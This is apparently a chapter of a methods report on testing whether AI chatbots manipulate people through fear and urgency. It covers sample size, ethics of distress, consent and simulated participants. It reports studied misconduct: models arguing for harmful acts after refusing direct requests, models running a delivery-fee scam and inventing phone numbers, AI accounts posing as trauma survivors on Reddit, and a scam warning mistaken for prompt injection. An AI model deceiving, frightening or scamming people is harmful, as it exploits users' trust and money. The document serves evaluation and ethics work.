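### How many people the trial needs

The required number depends on the smallest effect the evaluator wants to detect. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting it (the trial's power) with a two-sided 5 per cent significance test. For two groups in which shares p₁ and p₂ choose Plan B, the number needed in each group is roughly:

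n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance test and 0.84 from the power. If 20 per cent choose Plan B after the calm message and 25 per cent after the threat, then:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

Salvi and colleagues had about 400 people in each group because they wanted to detect a difference of about 10 points. A trial that size would detect a rise from 20 to 25 per cent only about 40 per cent of the time.

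The evaluator may also want to know whether a threat does more harm when there is a deadline. Suppose 20 per cent choose Plan B with neither, 22 per cent with the threat alone, 22 per cent with the deadline alone and 29 per cent with both. The threat adds 2 points without a deadline and 7 points with one. The difference between those effects, 5 points, is the interaction. Its estimate uses four uncertain percentages instead of two, so the formula needs all four:

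n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716 + 0.1716 + 0.2059) / 0.05² ≈ 2,224

That number is per cell, so the trial would need about 8,900 people in total. A trial designed only to detect separate 5-point effects of threat and deadline would need about 2,180 people, or 545 per cell, because every participant would contribute to both comparisons.

In *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers often confuse two purposes of a factorial design, which are to look for an interaction between treatments and to save money by testing two treatments at once. Many researchers look for an interaction without recruiting enough people to find one. Others use the design to save money, which works only if the treatments don't interact, but don't report whether they checked for an interaction. Kahan and colleagues ask researchers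 to state their purpose in advance and say whether their sample size allows for an interaction.

According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, Neyman thought that factorial experiments worked very well only where there were no interactions, and Yates replied that nobody could find an interaction without running a factorial experiment. Yates's point is stronger for fear and urgency, because fraudsters routinely combine the two and the combination is plausibly worse. But Neyman's objection is a reason to treat averages with care. In the example, the threat adds 2 points in one deadline condition and 7 in the other, so the evaluator should report both figures, because the average of 4.5 is wrong for both conditions.

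An evaluator who tests several effects also needs more participants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent. In one calculation in *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025), 720 participants were enough to test two main effects and their interaction separately, but 1,056 were needed to control the error rate across all three tests. The simplest way to avoid this increase is to name the interaction as the primary test before the trial starts and treat the other tests as secondary.

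With 1,090 people in the control group and 1,090 in each free-conversation group, the trial would need about 12,200 participants, somewhat more than Google DeepMind recruited for its nine studies combined. An evaluator who can't afford that many could start by comparing the calm and threatening messages without a deadline, using 2,180 people, and test the interaction later. This would be much better than running all four cells with 300 people in each.

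Asking participants to rate their preference before the chat could reduce these numbers. In the donation study by Maier and colleagues, the amount people first said they would give accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in their final donation. Adjusting for that first amount makes the comparison between groups more precise. The gain is usually smaller for a yes-or-no choice, and stating a preference may make people stick to it.

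#### When only some people feel afraid

A threatening message won't frighten everybody. In Kircanski and colleagues' experiment, between 52 and 59 per cent of each age group reacted as intended in each of the two arousing conditions. Suppose a threat frightens 60 per cent of readers, makes them 5 percentage points more likely to choose Plan B, and does nothing to the rest. The average effect across the whole group is then 0.6 × 5, or 3 points.

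The required sample grows with the square of the shrinkage in the average effect. A drop from 5 points to 3 multiplies it by (5 / 3)², or about 2.8, so the evaluator would need about 3,000 people per group instead of 1,090. Making the threat more frightening can therefore help more than increasing the budget. If a pilot found wording that frightened 80 per cent of people, the average effect would be 4 points and the sample would grow only about 1.6 times.

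The main analysis should still include everyone in their original groups, but the evaluator can then estimate the effect on the people whom the message frightened:

3 / 0.6 = 5 points

Statisticians call this the complier-average effect, where compliers are people who would feel afraid after reading the threat but not after reading the calm message. The calculation assumes that the threat changed decisions only by making people afraid. If it also made unafraid people 1 point more likely to choose Plan B, perhaps by drawing their attention to the loss, the true effect on frightened people would be about 4.3 points. Researchers can't tell from the data whether this happened. The calculation also assumes that nobody would feel afraid after the calm message but not after the threat.

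Dividing by 0.6 is correct only if nobody in the calm group is afraid. If 20 per cent are, the usual formula divides by the difference, 0.4, and gives 7.5 points. This formula assumes that the threat has no effect on people who would have been afraid anyway. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, use almost this example to show how that assumption can fail, because a message designed to cause anxiety may well influence people who were already anxious. Their alternative divides by 0.6 and gives 5 points as the average effect on everyone who would be afraid after the threat, including those who would have been afraid without it. It still assumes that the threat has no average effect on people who remain unafraid.

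All of these calculations depend on knowing who was afraid, and people may deny fear or misreport it. If 75 per cent were afraid but only 60 per cent admitted it, the correct estimate would be 4 points instead of 5. Asking late makes misreporting worse. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people at the end of a long survey which kind of campaign contact they had read about. Between 54 and 98 per cent gave the answer that matched their group, depending on the condition and country.

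Nakamura and Imai show that three imperfect checks are enough to estimate the true share of people who took in a treatment, if the checks' errors are unrelated. They reanalysed an experiment on spotting false news in which about 82 per cent of people answered each of three comprehension questions correctly, but only 66 per cent answered all three correctly. Their method estimated that more than 66 per cent had taken in the lesson, so its estimate of the lesson's effect on those people was smaller than the standard method's.

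Three fear questions on one screen wouldn't meet their condition, because someone who is too embarrassed to admit fear on one question will probably deny it on all three. A better set might combine a rating, a skin conductance reading and a written description of how the participant felt, scored by a coder who doesn't know which message the participant read.

### Reporting a null result

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the threat had no effect. In Maier and colleagues' donation study, for example, people gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI and £30.40 with no advice, and the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.113). But a 95 per cent interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so the AI could have cut donations by a third. The researchers also calculated that the data were 2.4 times as likely if there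 was no difference as under the alternative they tested, which they describe as weak evidence.

Evaluators can get a clearer answer by setting an equivalence margin before the trial. This is the smallest effect that would matter, for example 3 percentage points, or 30 extra bad choices per 1,000 people. After the trial, they calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the effect, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level. If the whole interval lies between −3 and +3, they can report that any average effect was smaller than the margin.

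Suppose about a fifth of people choose Plan B and the threat raises this by 0.5 percentage points. With 1,090 people in each group, the interval runs from about −2.3 to 3.3, so this trial can't rule out an effect that matters. In the full factorial trial, with 4,448 people on each side of the comparison, it runs from about −0.9 to 1.9. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the larger trial supports concluding that the average effect is small. If the true effect is zero, the evaluator needs about 3,050 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of reaching that conclusion.

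The margin has to come from a judgement about harm. An evaluator who chooses it after seeing the data can always find one wide enough to pass, and a company testing its own model has a reason to prefer a wide one. The evaluator should also report that the result covers only a mild threat about £1.

#### When an average hides susceptible people

Even a convincing null result describes only the average effect. Suppose the threat raises the chance of choosing Plan B by 57 percentage points for one person in 20 and lowers it by 3 points for everyone else. The average effect is zero, so a large trial would probably find equivalence, even though the message is very effective on 5 per cent of people.

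Some evidence suggests that responses to AI persuasion are this uneven. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from a chatbot, then used a computer program to sort 84 people into two groups by how their opinions had moved. One group of 44 moved an average of only 0.04 towards the chatbot's position on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 40 moved an average of 0.44. The overall average, about 0.23, describes neither group well. The group that moved more did so early and then drifted partway back, and emotional appeals were more common in its conversations.

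The grouping method would have split the sample in two even if responses had varied smoothly, so the split doesn't show that there are two kinds of people. The link with emotional appeals is only a correlation. But responses did vary widely, and a before-and-after average would have hidden that.

A single yes-or-no choice can't identify the susceptible people, because researchers can't observe what the same person would have done after the other message. If the threat changes a few people's beliefs a lot and doesn't affect the rest, belief ratings will usually be more spread out in the threat group than in the calm group, even if the averages are close. A wider spread can therefore be a warning that some people are susceptible.

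The evaluator can also choose a few likely subgroups in advance and measure the traits that define them before the chat. Obvious candidates are anxiety, recent stressful events and financial knowledge. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* found larger changes of belief among people with less financial knowledge. A subgroup that makes up a tenth of the factorial trial would contain about 890 people, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point effect of the threat. The trial would miss a modest difference but easily detect one of 57 points, provided that the evaluator had chosen the right subgroup. Recruiting extra people from the groups of most concern would improve the chance of detecting an effect.

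## Setting ethical limits on distress

Making the threat more frightening would improve the proposed trial and cost less than recruiting thousands of extra people, but it would mean deliberately upsetting participants who gain little beyond a small payment. An evaluator therefore needs to decide how much distress is acceptable before writing the messages.

### What the rules allow

Much of research ethics in the United States rests on the Belmont Report, which a national commission completed in 1979. Its three principles appear in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, an online copy from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS):

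- Respect for persons means treating people "as autonomous agents" and protecting those who are less able to decide for themselves.
- Beneficence means that researchers should "maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms".
- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

Researchers sometimes have to withhold information because participants who knew everything would behave differently. The commission accepted this if it is truly necessary, if any hidden risks to participants are not "more than minimal", and if the researchers plan to debrief participants by explaining what they did and correcting any false beliefs. Researchers must also answer direct questions about the study truthfully. The romance-scam experiment by Gressel and colleagues seems to conflict with this last condition, because the AI partner had instructions to deny being an AI.

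US regulations, as quoted in the University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks*, define a study as minimal risk if the harm or discomfort it is expected to cause is no more likely or severe than that "ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine medical or psychological tests.

CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* points out that it is unclear whose daily life the minimal-risk standard refers to. Someone in debt may receive frightening letters every week. If an evaluator judged risk against each participant's own life, a threatening message about money would count as minimal risk for the people it might hurt most. The "absolute" standard in the University of Washington's *Minimal risk* avoids this by using the same benchmark for everyone.

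US rules also exempt some harmless behavioural studies from full ethics review. Advice from a government committee, published by HHS (2017), helps show whether studies that induce fear and urgency would qualify. The committee accepted mild, passing discomfort, such as the stress of a timed mental task. It did not accept a study in which a simulated dating app turns down every student, even though the students know that the researchers are hiding something. Many students would feel humiliated by the rejection, and again on learning that it was staged.

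By this standard, a 60-second deadline would probably qualify. A threat of losing £1 might too, since the regulation's examples, quoted in Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*, include deciding how to divide a small sum of cash. Skin conductance sensors would rule out the exemption, because the committee excluded even a wearable activity tracker. A study that deceives people qualifies only if they agree in advance to be deceived.

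The American Psychological Association's Ethics Code has a stricter rule on deception. Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study has significant value and no honest method would work. Even then, they may not deceive them about research "reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress". The association is revising the code, and its *Ethics Committee Presents* listed an August 2026 session on the current draft, so evaluators should check the latest wording.

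The EU's AI Act has two research exemptions, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing "in real world conditions". An evaluator who tests a chatbot that is already on sale may therefore qualify for neither exemption. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) adds that researchers who combine a model with a user interface may have created a regulated AI system, and that some research involves practices the Act prohibits.

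The Act's ban on manipulation applies only if there is significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, so a trial in which people can lose 30p is very unlikely to break it. The Act defines real-world testing as testing outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. Volunteers choosing between invented protection plans are probably in a simulated environment, but strangers on a public forum are not. Even a study exempt from the Act has to follow other EU law and ordinary research ethics.

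### The people a careful study leaves out

The most informative test of the alarming chatbot would be to let it tell people with real savings that their fund was collapsing, then count how many moved their money. The participants couldn't know it was a test, so the study would cause the same harm it was meant to measure.

Researchers who screen participants to protect them from distress are most likely to exclude the people most at risk. Suppose a threat causes 2 extra bad choices per 100 people among the 90 per cent of the population who pass the screening, and 20 per 100 among the rest. The effect across the whole population is 3.8 per 100, but the researchers will measure only 2. A company could then cite the lower figure to describe its model as fairly safe.

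The Belmont principles don't fully settle whether anxious people should take part in these studies. The Belmont Report warns against choosing participants because they are "easy to manipulate", which is the trait researchers need to understand in a persuasion study. But it allows research on already burdened groups if the research is directly related to their situation. It also calls it unfair for some people to bear the risks of research while others get the benefits. If anxious people never take part, developers will design protections around the reactions of calm people.

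A sensible compromise is to admit people in stages. The evaluator starts with people at low risk, checks how they felt the next day, and then invites people who have moderate anxiety or have had a stressful year. The evaluator excludes people in an acute crisis from every stage. The report should state whom the evaluator excluded and avoid applying the results to them.

Age alone is a poor reason to exclude someone from the trial. Simpson cites evidence that older people are no more vulnerable to frightening advertisements than younger people, and may be more discerning. Caution is better justified for people who doubt their ability to act because, according to Simpson, a frightening message can strengthen their belief that they can't avoid the danger. The trial should therefore always pair a threat with an easy way to remove it.

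Evaluators could also test people who are already stressed. Athabasca University's *Principle G* suggests patients in a dentist's waiting room or students about to take a test. Evaluators could give them a calm recommendation and see whether they accept it more readily than they would on an ordinary day. This adds no frightening content, although it would still be wrong to steer them towards a choice that left them much worse off.

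### Experiments without consent

In January 2012, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to test whether emotions spread between people online. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words. The researchers, from Facebook and Cornell University, treated acceptance of the site's data policy as consent. Users didn't know they were in an experiment and couldn't leave it. The journal that published the results in 2014 later added an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out.

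Defenders of the study reasonably argued that the effect was tiny, and that companies constantly adjust their websites to see what keeps people reading, so criticizing the few that publish may only encourage secrecy. But the researchers couldn't be sure the effect would be tiny before running the experiment, and the published paper describes no attempt to exclude children or people with depression. The prevalence of commercial testing is a better reason to ask users' permission more often than to excuse researchers who didn't ask.

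University of Zurich researchers studied AI persuasion on Reddit users without their informed consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The accounts posed as people, including a trauma counsellor and a rape survivor. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to infer the user's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. In one prompt, they falsely told a model that the users had given informed consent.

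The university's ethics committee advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish the results.

The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic, and said that they had read every comment before posting it. People who expect persuasion may indeed behave differently, but an evaluator can't screen people who don't know they are in a trial, and they can't ask to stop. Even after reviewing the comments, the researchers couldn't know who would read them. A survivor of assault might have confided in an account whose story a model had made up.

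### Consent and debriefing in recent AI studies

In their trial for Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues considered it "not defensible to induce real harm" in an experiment. This is one reason they used invented funds, supplements and campaign groups. They did mislead participants, for example by telling those in the finance and health studies that they were trying out a new AI platform. Afterwards, the researchers showed every participant a video and a written explanation and required them to take a quiz on both.

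An internal Google DeepMind ethics committee, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. An outside chair is a useful check, although the company still runs the committee that judges research on its own product. The quiz on the explanation is also useful, because people often click through explanations without reading them. But someone who understands the explanation well enough to pass may still be upset.

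King wrote in March 2026 that the company was still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to consent to deception. In the first of four experiments, 140 students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with a model that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers told the students in the consent form that some deception was necessary and that they would explain everything at the end.

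That explanation matters because researchers can't rely on people to notice that a chatbot has misled them. When participants didn't learn the correct answers as they went along, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for one that was always right.

A general warning about deception is adequate for a study that asks about physics, but probably not for one that tries to frighten people. The University of Arizona's *Deception Research* (2022) tells researchers not to deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. Someone who would accept a few wrong answers might refuse to let a chatbot frighten them, so the consent form has to mention frightening messages.

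### What participants feel and believe afterwards

The Trier test, the mock job interview described earlier, gives some idea of how people recover from deliberate stress. Cortisol usually returns to normal within an hour or two, and published studies rarely mention lasting harm. However, most of these studies follow people only on the day of the test, so they would miss someone who lay awake that night going over a humiliating interview.

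Deception by itself seems to cause little distress. In a 1998 study by the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Chuck Huff, students who were given false feedback reported few ill effects. But those who learned about the deception became more suspicious of psychology experiments, and remained so three months later. If a company tests one model after another on the same online panel, experienced participants may stop believing anything the chatbot tells them.

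False beliefs can also survive a debriefing. In a 1975 experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. The researchers then explained that the scores had nothing to do with their answers, but people given high scores still rated their ability at the task higher than people given low scores did. The effect was much weaker when the researchers also explained how false impressions persist after people learn that the evidence was invented. People had probably thought of their own reasons for the score, which the ordinary debriefing didn't address.

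#### Correcting beliefs that an AI created

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on correcting beliefs. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. The consent form warned that some of the information might be inaccurate.

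Everyone whose model had argued for the theory then went through a two-part debriefing. They first read that the AI might have used false or invented information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a second model that had the full transcript and instructions to identify and rebut each false claim. In one conversation about chemtrails, chemicals that governments supposedly release from aircraft, a participant's belief rose from 49 to 99 out of 100, then fell to 10 after the correction.

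| Average change in belief, out of 100 | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | Standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| After the model argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |

These are encouraging results, and a personal correction of this kind is cheap enough for any AI trial to use. But they leave several doubts about lasting repair:

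- Costello and colleagues took the final rating straight after the correction. Participants had just learned which answer the researchers considered true, and some may have given it out of politeness. A rating a week later would be more convincing.
- The conversations also slightly increased belief in other conspiracy theories that the model hadn't mentioned. The researchers measured this before the correction and didn't measure it again, so we don't know whether it disappeared.
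- Average recovery can hide people who didn't recover. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of those who heard the case for a theory had moved at least 40 points towards it. An evaluator should report how many people still hold the false belief more strongly than they did at the start.
- The correction dealt with beliefs, and fear may fade more slowly. The woman with the savings could accept that her fund isn't collapsing and still feel uneasy whenever she thinks about it.

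### How much distress is justified

The strictest view is that nobody should deliberately upset people to find out what a commercial model can do, because participants bear most of the discomfort, mostly for the company's benefit. The Belmont Report cites the physiologist Claude Bernard's principle that researchers shouldn't injure one person, whatever the benefit to others.

Taken literally, this view would forbid honestly telling someone that they could lose £1, a warning no worse than those on parking signs. Developers would also release models without knowing how they affect frightened people, exposing the public without consent or debriefing. This reply is persuasive only if the trial could change a decision. If a company would release the model whatever the result, participants would be upset for nothing. The evaluator should therefore write down in advance which results would lead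 to a delay or a new safeguard.

A more moderate view allows distress that is mild, brief and reversible, if people agree to it. This fits the US rules well. Its main weakness is that mild threats reveal little about severe ones. A trial could compare the loss of 50p with the loss of £1 and see whether the effect grows, but that wouldn't justify an estimate for £40,000. Excluding severe threats may matter less than this suggests, because in the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, the most frightening messages were on average no more persuasive than moderately frightening ones, although the estimate was imprecise.

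An evaluator who promises an ethics committee that participants' fear will pass is making a prediction, and should check it by measuring their fear again afterwards, including among those who left early.

Some researchers would allow more distressing procedures when there is no other way to get the knowledge. The usual example is Stanley Milgram's 1960s study of obedience, in which people believed they were giving another participant electric shocks. Gureckis Lab's *Research Ethics*, a teaching page, describes it as one of psychology's most important results and as severely stressful for participants. When Milgram later surveyed the participants, 84 per cent said they were glad to have taken part. But people who have been through something unpleasant have a reason to decide it was worthwhile, and their gladness doesn't show that the researcher was entitled to put them through it.

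The American Psychological Association's rule limits this approach. Volunteers can agree to a mock interview after researchers tell them honestly that it will be stressful. But the chatbot's story about the collapsing fund frightens people only if they believe it, so researchers can't be honest about it beforehand. There is therefore no good case for telling people that they are about to lose their savings, though there may be one for a separate laboratory study in which healthy volunteers agree to a stressful interview and then hear a harmless recommendation.

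For routine tests of new models, the moderate view is the most defensible. The evaluator should also first ask whether the question needs human participants, since simulations and existing records can answer part of it.

### A working protocol

The following rules would suit the trial with the £2 bonus and the two protection plans:

- Screening: the evaluator asks about severe anxiety, recent bereavement and recent losses to fraud, and leaves those people out of the first round. They still receive payment for their time.
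- Consent: everyone reads a plain statement, such as "A chat assistant may try to influence a choice about your bonus. It may use alarming language or a time limit, and some details of the study will stay hidden until the end."
- Ceiling on threats: the assistant may threaten only the £1. It may not mention participants' health, homes, families or real savings, or insult them.
- Leaving: every screen has a button that ends the session and opens the debriefing.
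- Stopping: the evaluator pauses the trial after any serious reaction, and someone outside the project decides whether it can resume.
- Debriefing: participants learn what the assistant was trying to do and why, answer a short quiz, and can withdraw their data.
- Follow-up: the next day, everyone rates their mood and fear again and says whether the study affected their sleep. They also receive the name of a person to contact.

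The warning in the consent form will probably make the messages less effective than they would be on an unsuspecting person. Every group reads the same warning, so the comparison between groups is still fair. But the evaluator should say that the effect might be larger without the warning.

In free conversation, setting a fixed limit isn't enough because the model writes its own messages. A second model can check each message before the participant sees it and block any that exceed the limit. The evaluator should count the blocked messages, because they show what the model would otherwise have sent. The measured effect then applies only to the tactics that reached participants.

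#### Paying people who leave

If people lost money by leaving the study, they might stay because they needed the payment. But if everyone who left received the full £2, some would leave to earn more. Paying people who leave £1.80 avoids both problems, because it equals what people receive for choosing Plan A, the better plan. The consent form should state this amount. People who don't return the next day should still receive their bonus from the first choice, once the deadline for replying has passed.

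The analysis counts anyone who leaves as not having chosen Plan B. The evaluator should also report how many people left each group, because driving people away is also an effect of the message.

#### When to debrief

The proposed trial asks people to choose again the next day, before they learn the trial's purpose. Under the American Psychological Association's code, researchers should explain a deception as early as they can and no later than the end of data collection. Waiting a day is easier to justify because everything the assistant says is true, so nobody leaves the session with a false belief about money. Anyone who withdraws or reports distress should get the explanation immediately.

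If the evaluator tests false warnings instead, everyone should receive a correction on the same day, like the one Costello and colleagues used. The trial could then no longer measure whether people change their minds after calming down on their own. That loss is acceptable because, without the correction, a false warning could leave someone frightened overnight.

#### Deciding when to stop

BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* makes the lead researcher responsible for monitoring distressed participants and responding appropriately. To do this consistently, the evaluator has to define a serious reaction before the trial starts, such as a panic attack, a request for urgent help, or distress that still disrupts sleep or work the next day. In a live conversation, software can end the session and alert a staff member if someone writes that they are panicking or asks the assistant to stop.

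Measuring milder reactions requires a comparison group, because people have bad days for other reasons. Suppose 12 of 600 people feel much worse the day after a calm message, and 24 of 600 do after a threatening one. The threat probably made about 2 extra people in every 100 feel much worse, with a 95 per cent interval from just above 0 to about 4. Without the calm group, an evaluator would attribute all 24 cases to the threatening message.

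A small pilot with no serious reactions is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none among 300 people is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so a rate that high would still be compatible with the result. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people:

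3 / 300 = 1%

In the full factorial trial, 4,448 people would receive a threatening message, so a 1 per cent rate of serious reactions would mean about 44 cases. To bring the upper limit on that rate down to 0.1 per cent, the evaluator would need about 3,000 people with no serious reaction. It is therefore safer to enlarge the trial in steps and check the follow-up answers before each step. If one person in the first 300 has a serious reaction, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

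These limits also assume that the evaluator hears about every reaction. If 30 of the 300 participants don't answer the next day, the most upset could be among them, so the evaluator should try to reach all 30 before exposing anyone else.

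## Testing without frightening people

An evaluator can avoid most of these risks by running cheaper tests first and holding a human trial only if those tests show it is needed. The cheapest tests use no participants. Others replace the participant with a language model, ask people to watch a scam instead of experiencing one, or use records of past frauds. All of these tests can answer some questions about fear and urgency, but none directly measures how much an AI's frightening message changes a decision.

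### Counting tactics

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models try to persuade people of harmful things. In its Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation, a model is told to convince a simulated user of one of 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to support for murder. Another model then marks whether each message is an attempt to persuade, regardless of whether it would convince anyone. GPT-4o refused every direct request for help with 100 clearly harmful acts but tried to talk the user into 59 of them, which a test of refusals alone would have missed.

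*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the evaluation on newer models. On the clearly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade. Gemini 3 Pro, the model in Google DeepMind's trial, attempted persuasion on almost all of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 35 per cent.

These results show how readily a model argues for something harmful, but not how it argues. A calm list of statistics and a threat both count as one attempt, so the score wouldn't change if a model switched from statistics to threats. Kowal and colleagues also had the marking model grade how strong the persuasion was, but on a 100-point scale it did little better than chance and kept giving certain scores, such as 85.

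The rates also depend on the model's settings and the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90 per cent of the harmful topics at a low reasoning setting and about 25 per cent at a high one. Removing two sentences from the prompt, including one that told the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it", lowered the rate to 75 per cent. Evaluators should therefore try several prompts and settings and report the range.

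*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a test called PersuSafety to score 15 individual tactics, including fear-mongering and "false scarcity", which it defines to include false urgency. However, the persuading model received the full list of tactics in its prompt, so the scores don't show what it would do without that list. The marking model gave each tactic 0 if it was absent, 1 if its use was unclear and 2 if its use was clear, so a conversation with one obvious threat scores the same as one with ten.

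Akbulut and colleagues describe *DarkBench* (2025) as a test of design patterns such as sneaking, sycophancy and tactics for keeping users. It is less relevant here because a model could avoid all three and still invent deadlines.

#### Tactics in everyday conversation

Models seem to use little fear or urgency when nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations with five models, starting each conversation with a Reddit question about marketing, politics, mental health or general knowledge. They found logical appeals in 68.9 per cent of the models' replies, but no threats and little or no time pressure. People answering the same questions on Reddit sometimes used threats and time pressure.

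The audit covered 7,657 replies. By the rule of three, finding no threats in that many independent replies would put the upper limit on the threat rate at about 0.04 per cent. The true limit is higher because these replies were not independent, since all the conversations grew out of only 40 questions. The researchers also had just 53 hand-labelled AI replies to test their automatic marker on, too few to show whether it would catch a rare threat.

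The audit is useful evidence about ordinary advice, but the models had nothing to sell. When the researchers told them to be persuasive, they used even more logic. This fits the earlier finding that models persuade mostly through information, but it doesn't show what a model would do if someone asked it to frighten people.

### Replacing the participant with a model

A simulated target lets an evaluator see how a conversation develops and whether the target gives in. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten models on a common marketplace scam. The seller offers free garden furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, and never delivers. The prompt told each model to get the buyer to send the money, but never called the arrangement a scam. The same model also played the buyer, using one of four scripts.

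| Simulated buyer | What the script requires before payment | Paid in advance, when the seller took part |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Details of where to send the money | 89% |
| Progressive | Payment details, prompt delivery and steady terms | 87% |
| Cautious | The same, plus some reassurance, such as paying half on delivery | 92% |
| Guarded | Payment details and a sign that the seller can be traced, such as a phone number | 21% |

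Of the 1,200 conversations, 737 ended with an advance payment. Sellers persuaded some guarded buyers by inventing an identity. Moonshot's model Kimi K3 made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

The test gives good evidence that many models will run this scam, but it can't show whether urgency works. The guarded buyer was scripted not to be persuaded by urgency or pressure, and the cautious buyer was scripted to be put off by pressure. The credulous buyer needed so little persuasion that a deadline could hardly have helped. Liu and colleagues built in the opposite result by scripting an "anxious" target to be extra receptive to urgent offers, so if that target gives in to a deadline, the model playing it has only followed its instructions.

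Evaluators should score conversations by what happens to the buyer's money, as Squire did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro never refused to play the seller, so on a count of refusals they would have scored no better than models that kept demanding money. But they agreed to payment on delivery in 59 of 60 conversations with the guarded buyer.

The buyers also made mistakes that people wouldn't make. Meta's model Muse Spark sometimes stopped selling and warned the buyer about the scam. In 35 conversations, the Muse buyer treated such a warning as a possible prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model's instructions), and some buyers ignored the warning and paid. An evaluator can find errors like this by reading the transcripts and using the same buyer model against every seller. If the ranking of sellers changes with a different buyer model, the ranking partly reflects how easily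 the buyers are fooled.

#### How simulated people change the model's behaviour

A simulated target can also change how often the persuading model uses manipulative cues. Akbulut and colleagues ran their policy conversations with both synthetic and real participants. Under explicit steering, 64.5 per cent of the model's responses to synthetic participants contained a manipulative cue, compared with 30.3 per cent of those to real people. Without that steering, the figures were 22.3 and 8.8 per cent.

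The rates were higher with synthetic participants than with human ones, but explicit steering roughly tripled the rate with both. Simulation may therefore be better for comparing two versions of a model than for estimating how often real users will encounter a tactic.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the higher rates to differences in how real and synthetic participants behave. Half of the synthetic personas were told to resist or challenge the model, which may have led it to use more cues. Simulation could test, without frightening anyone, whether the model uses fear because persuasion is failing, which was the main alternative explanation for the negative correlation in Google DeepMind's trial. Evaluators decide which simulated users resist, so they could compare the model's use of fear toward resistant users with its use toward agreeable ones.

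When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o about its target's personality, it scored 1.80 out of 2 for manipulative emotional appeals with emotionally sensitive targets and 1.12 with resilient ones. So a model can adjust its tactics to the target, but this doesn't show that those tactics would work on an emotionally sensitive person.

#### Whether simulated people respond like real ones

There seems to be no published test of whether simulated people respond to fear or deadlines as real people do, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. A model playing a person can write that its heart is racing, but it has no adrenaline and no savings to lose. Telling it that it has 60 seconds to decide doesn't shorten its time to think.

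An evaluator could check whether simulated participants respond as people do by repeating human experiments with them. In the email experiment by Jones and colleagues, for example, a time limit made people slightly worse at telling phishing from genuine emails. A simulation that showed no drop in accuracy, or a much larger one, would be a poor guide to the effects of time pressure. Unpublished experiments would make a better test because published results may be in the model's training data. Even if the simulation matched human results under time limits, that wouldn't show it was accurate about fear.

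### Asking people to watch

The next step is to show people a scam without making them its target. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had participants follow a staged phone call from a man who claimed to be a prosecutor's investigator. He said that police had found bank accounts in the participant's name at a crime scene, announced a recorded interview, asked for bank details and threatened a summons. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the call might be real or a scam. Three groups of 30 people received either no warnings, one warning, or repeated predictions of what the caller would say next.

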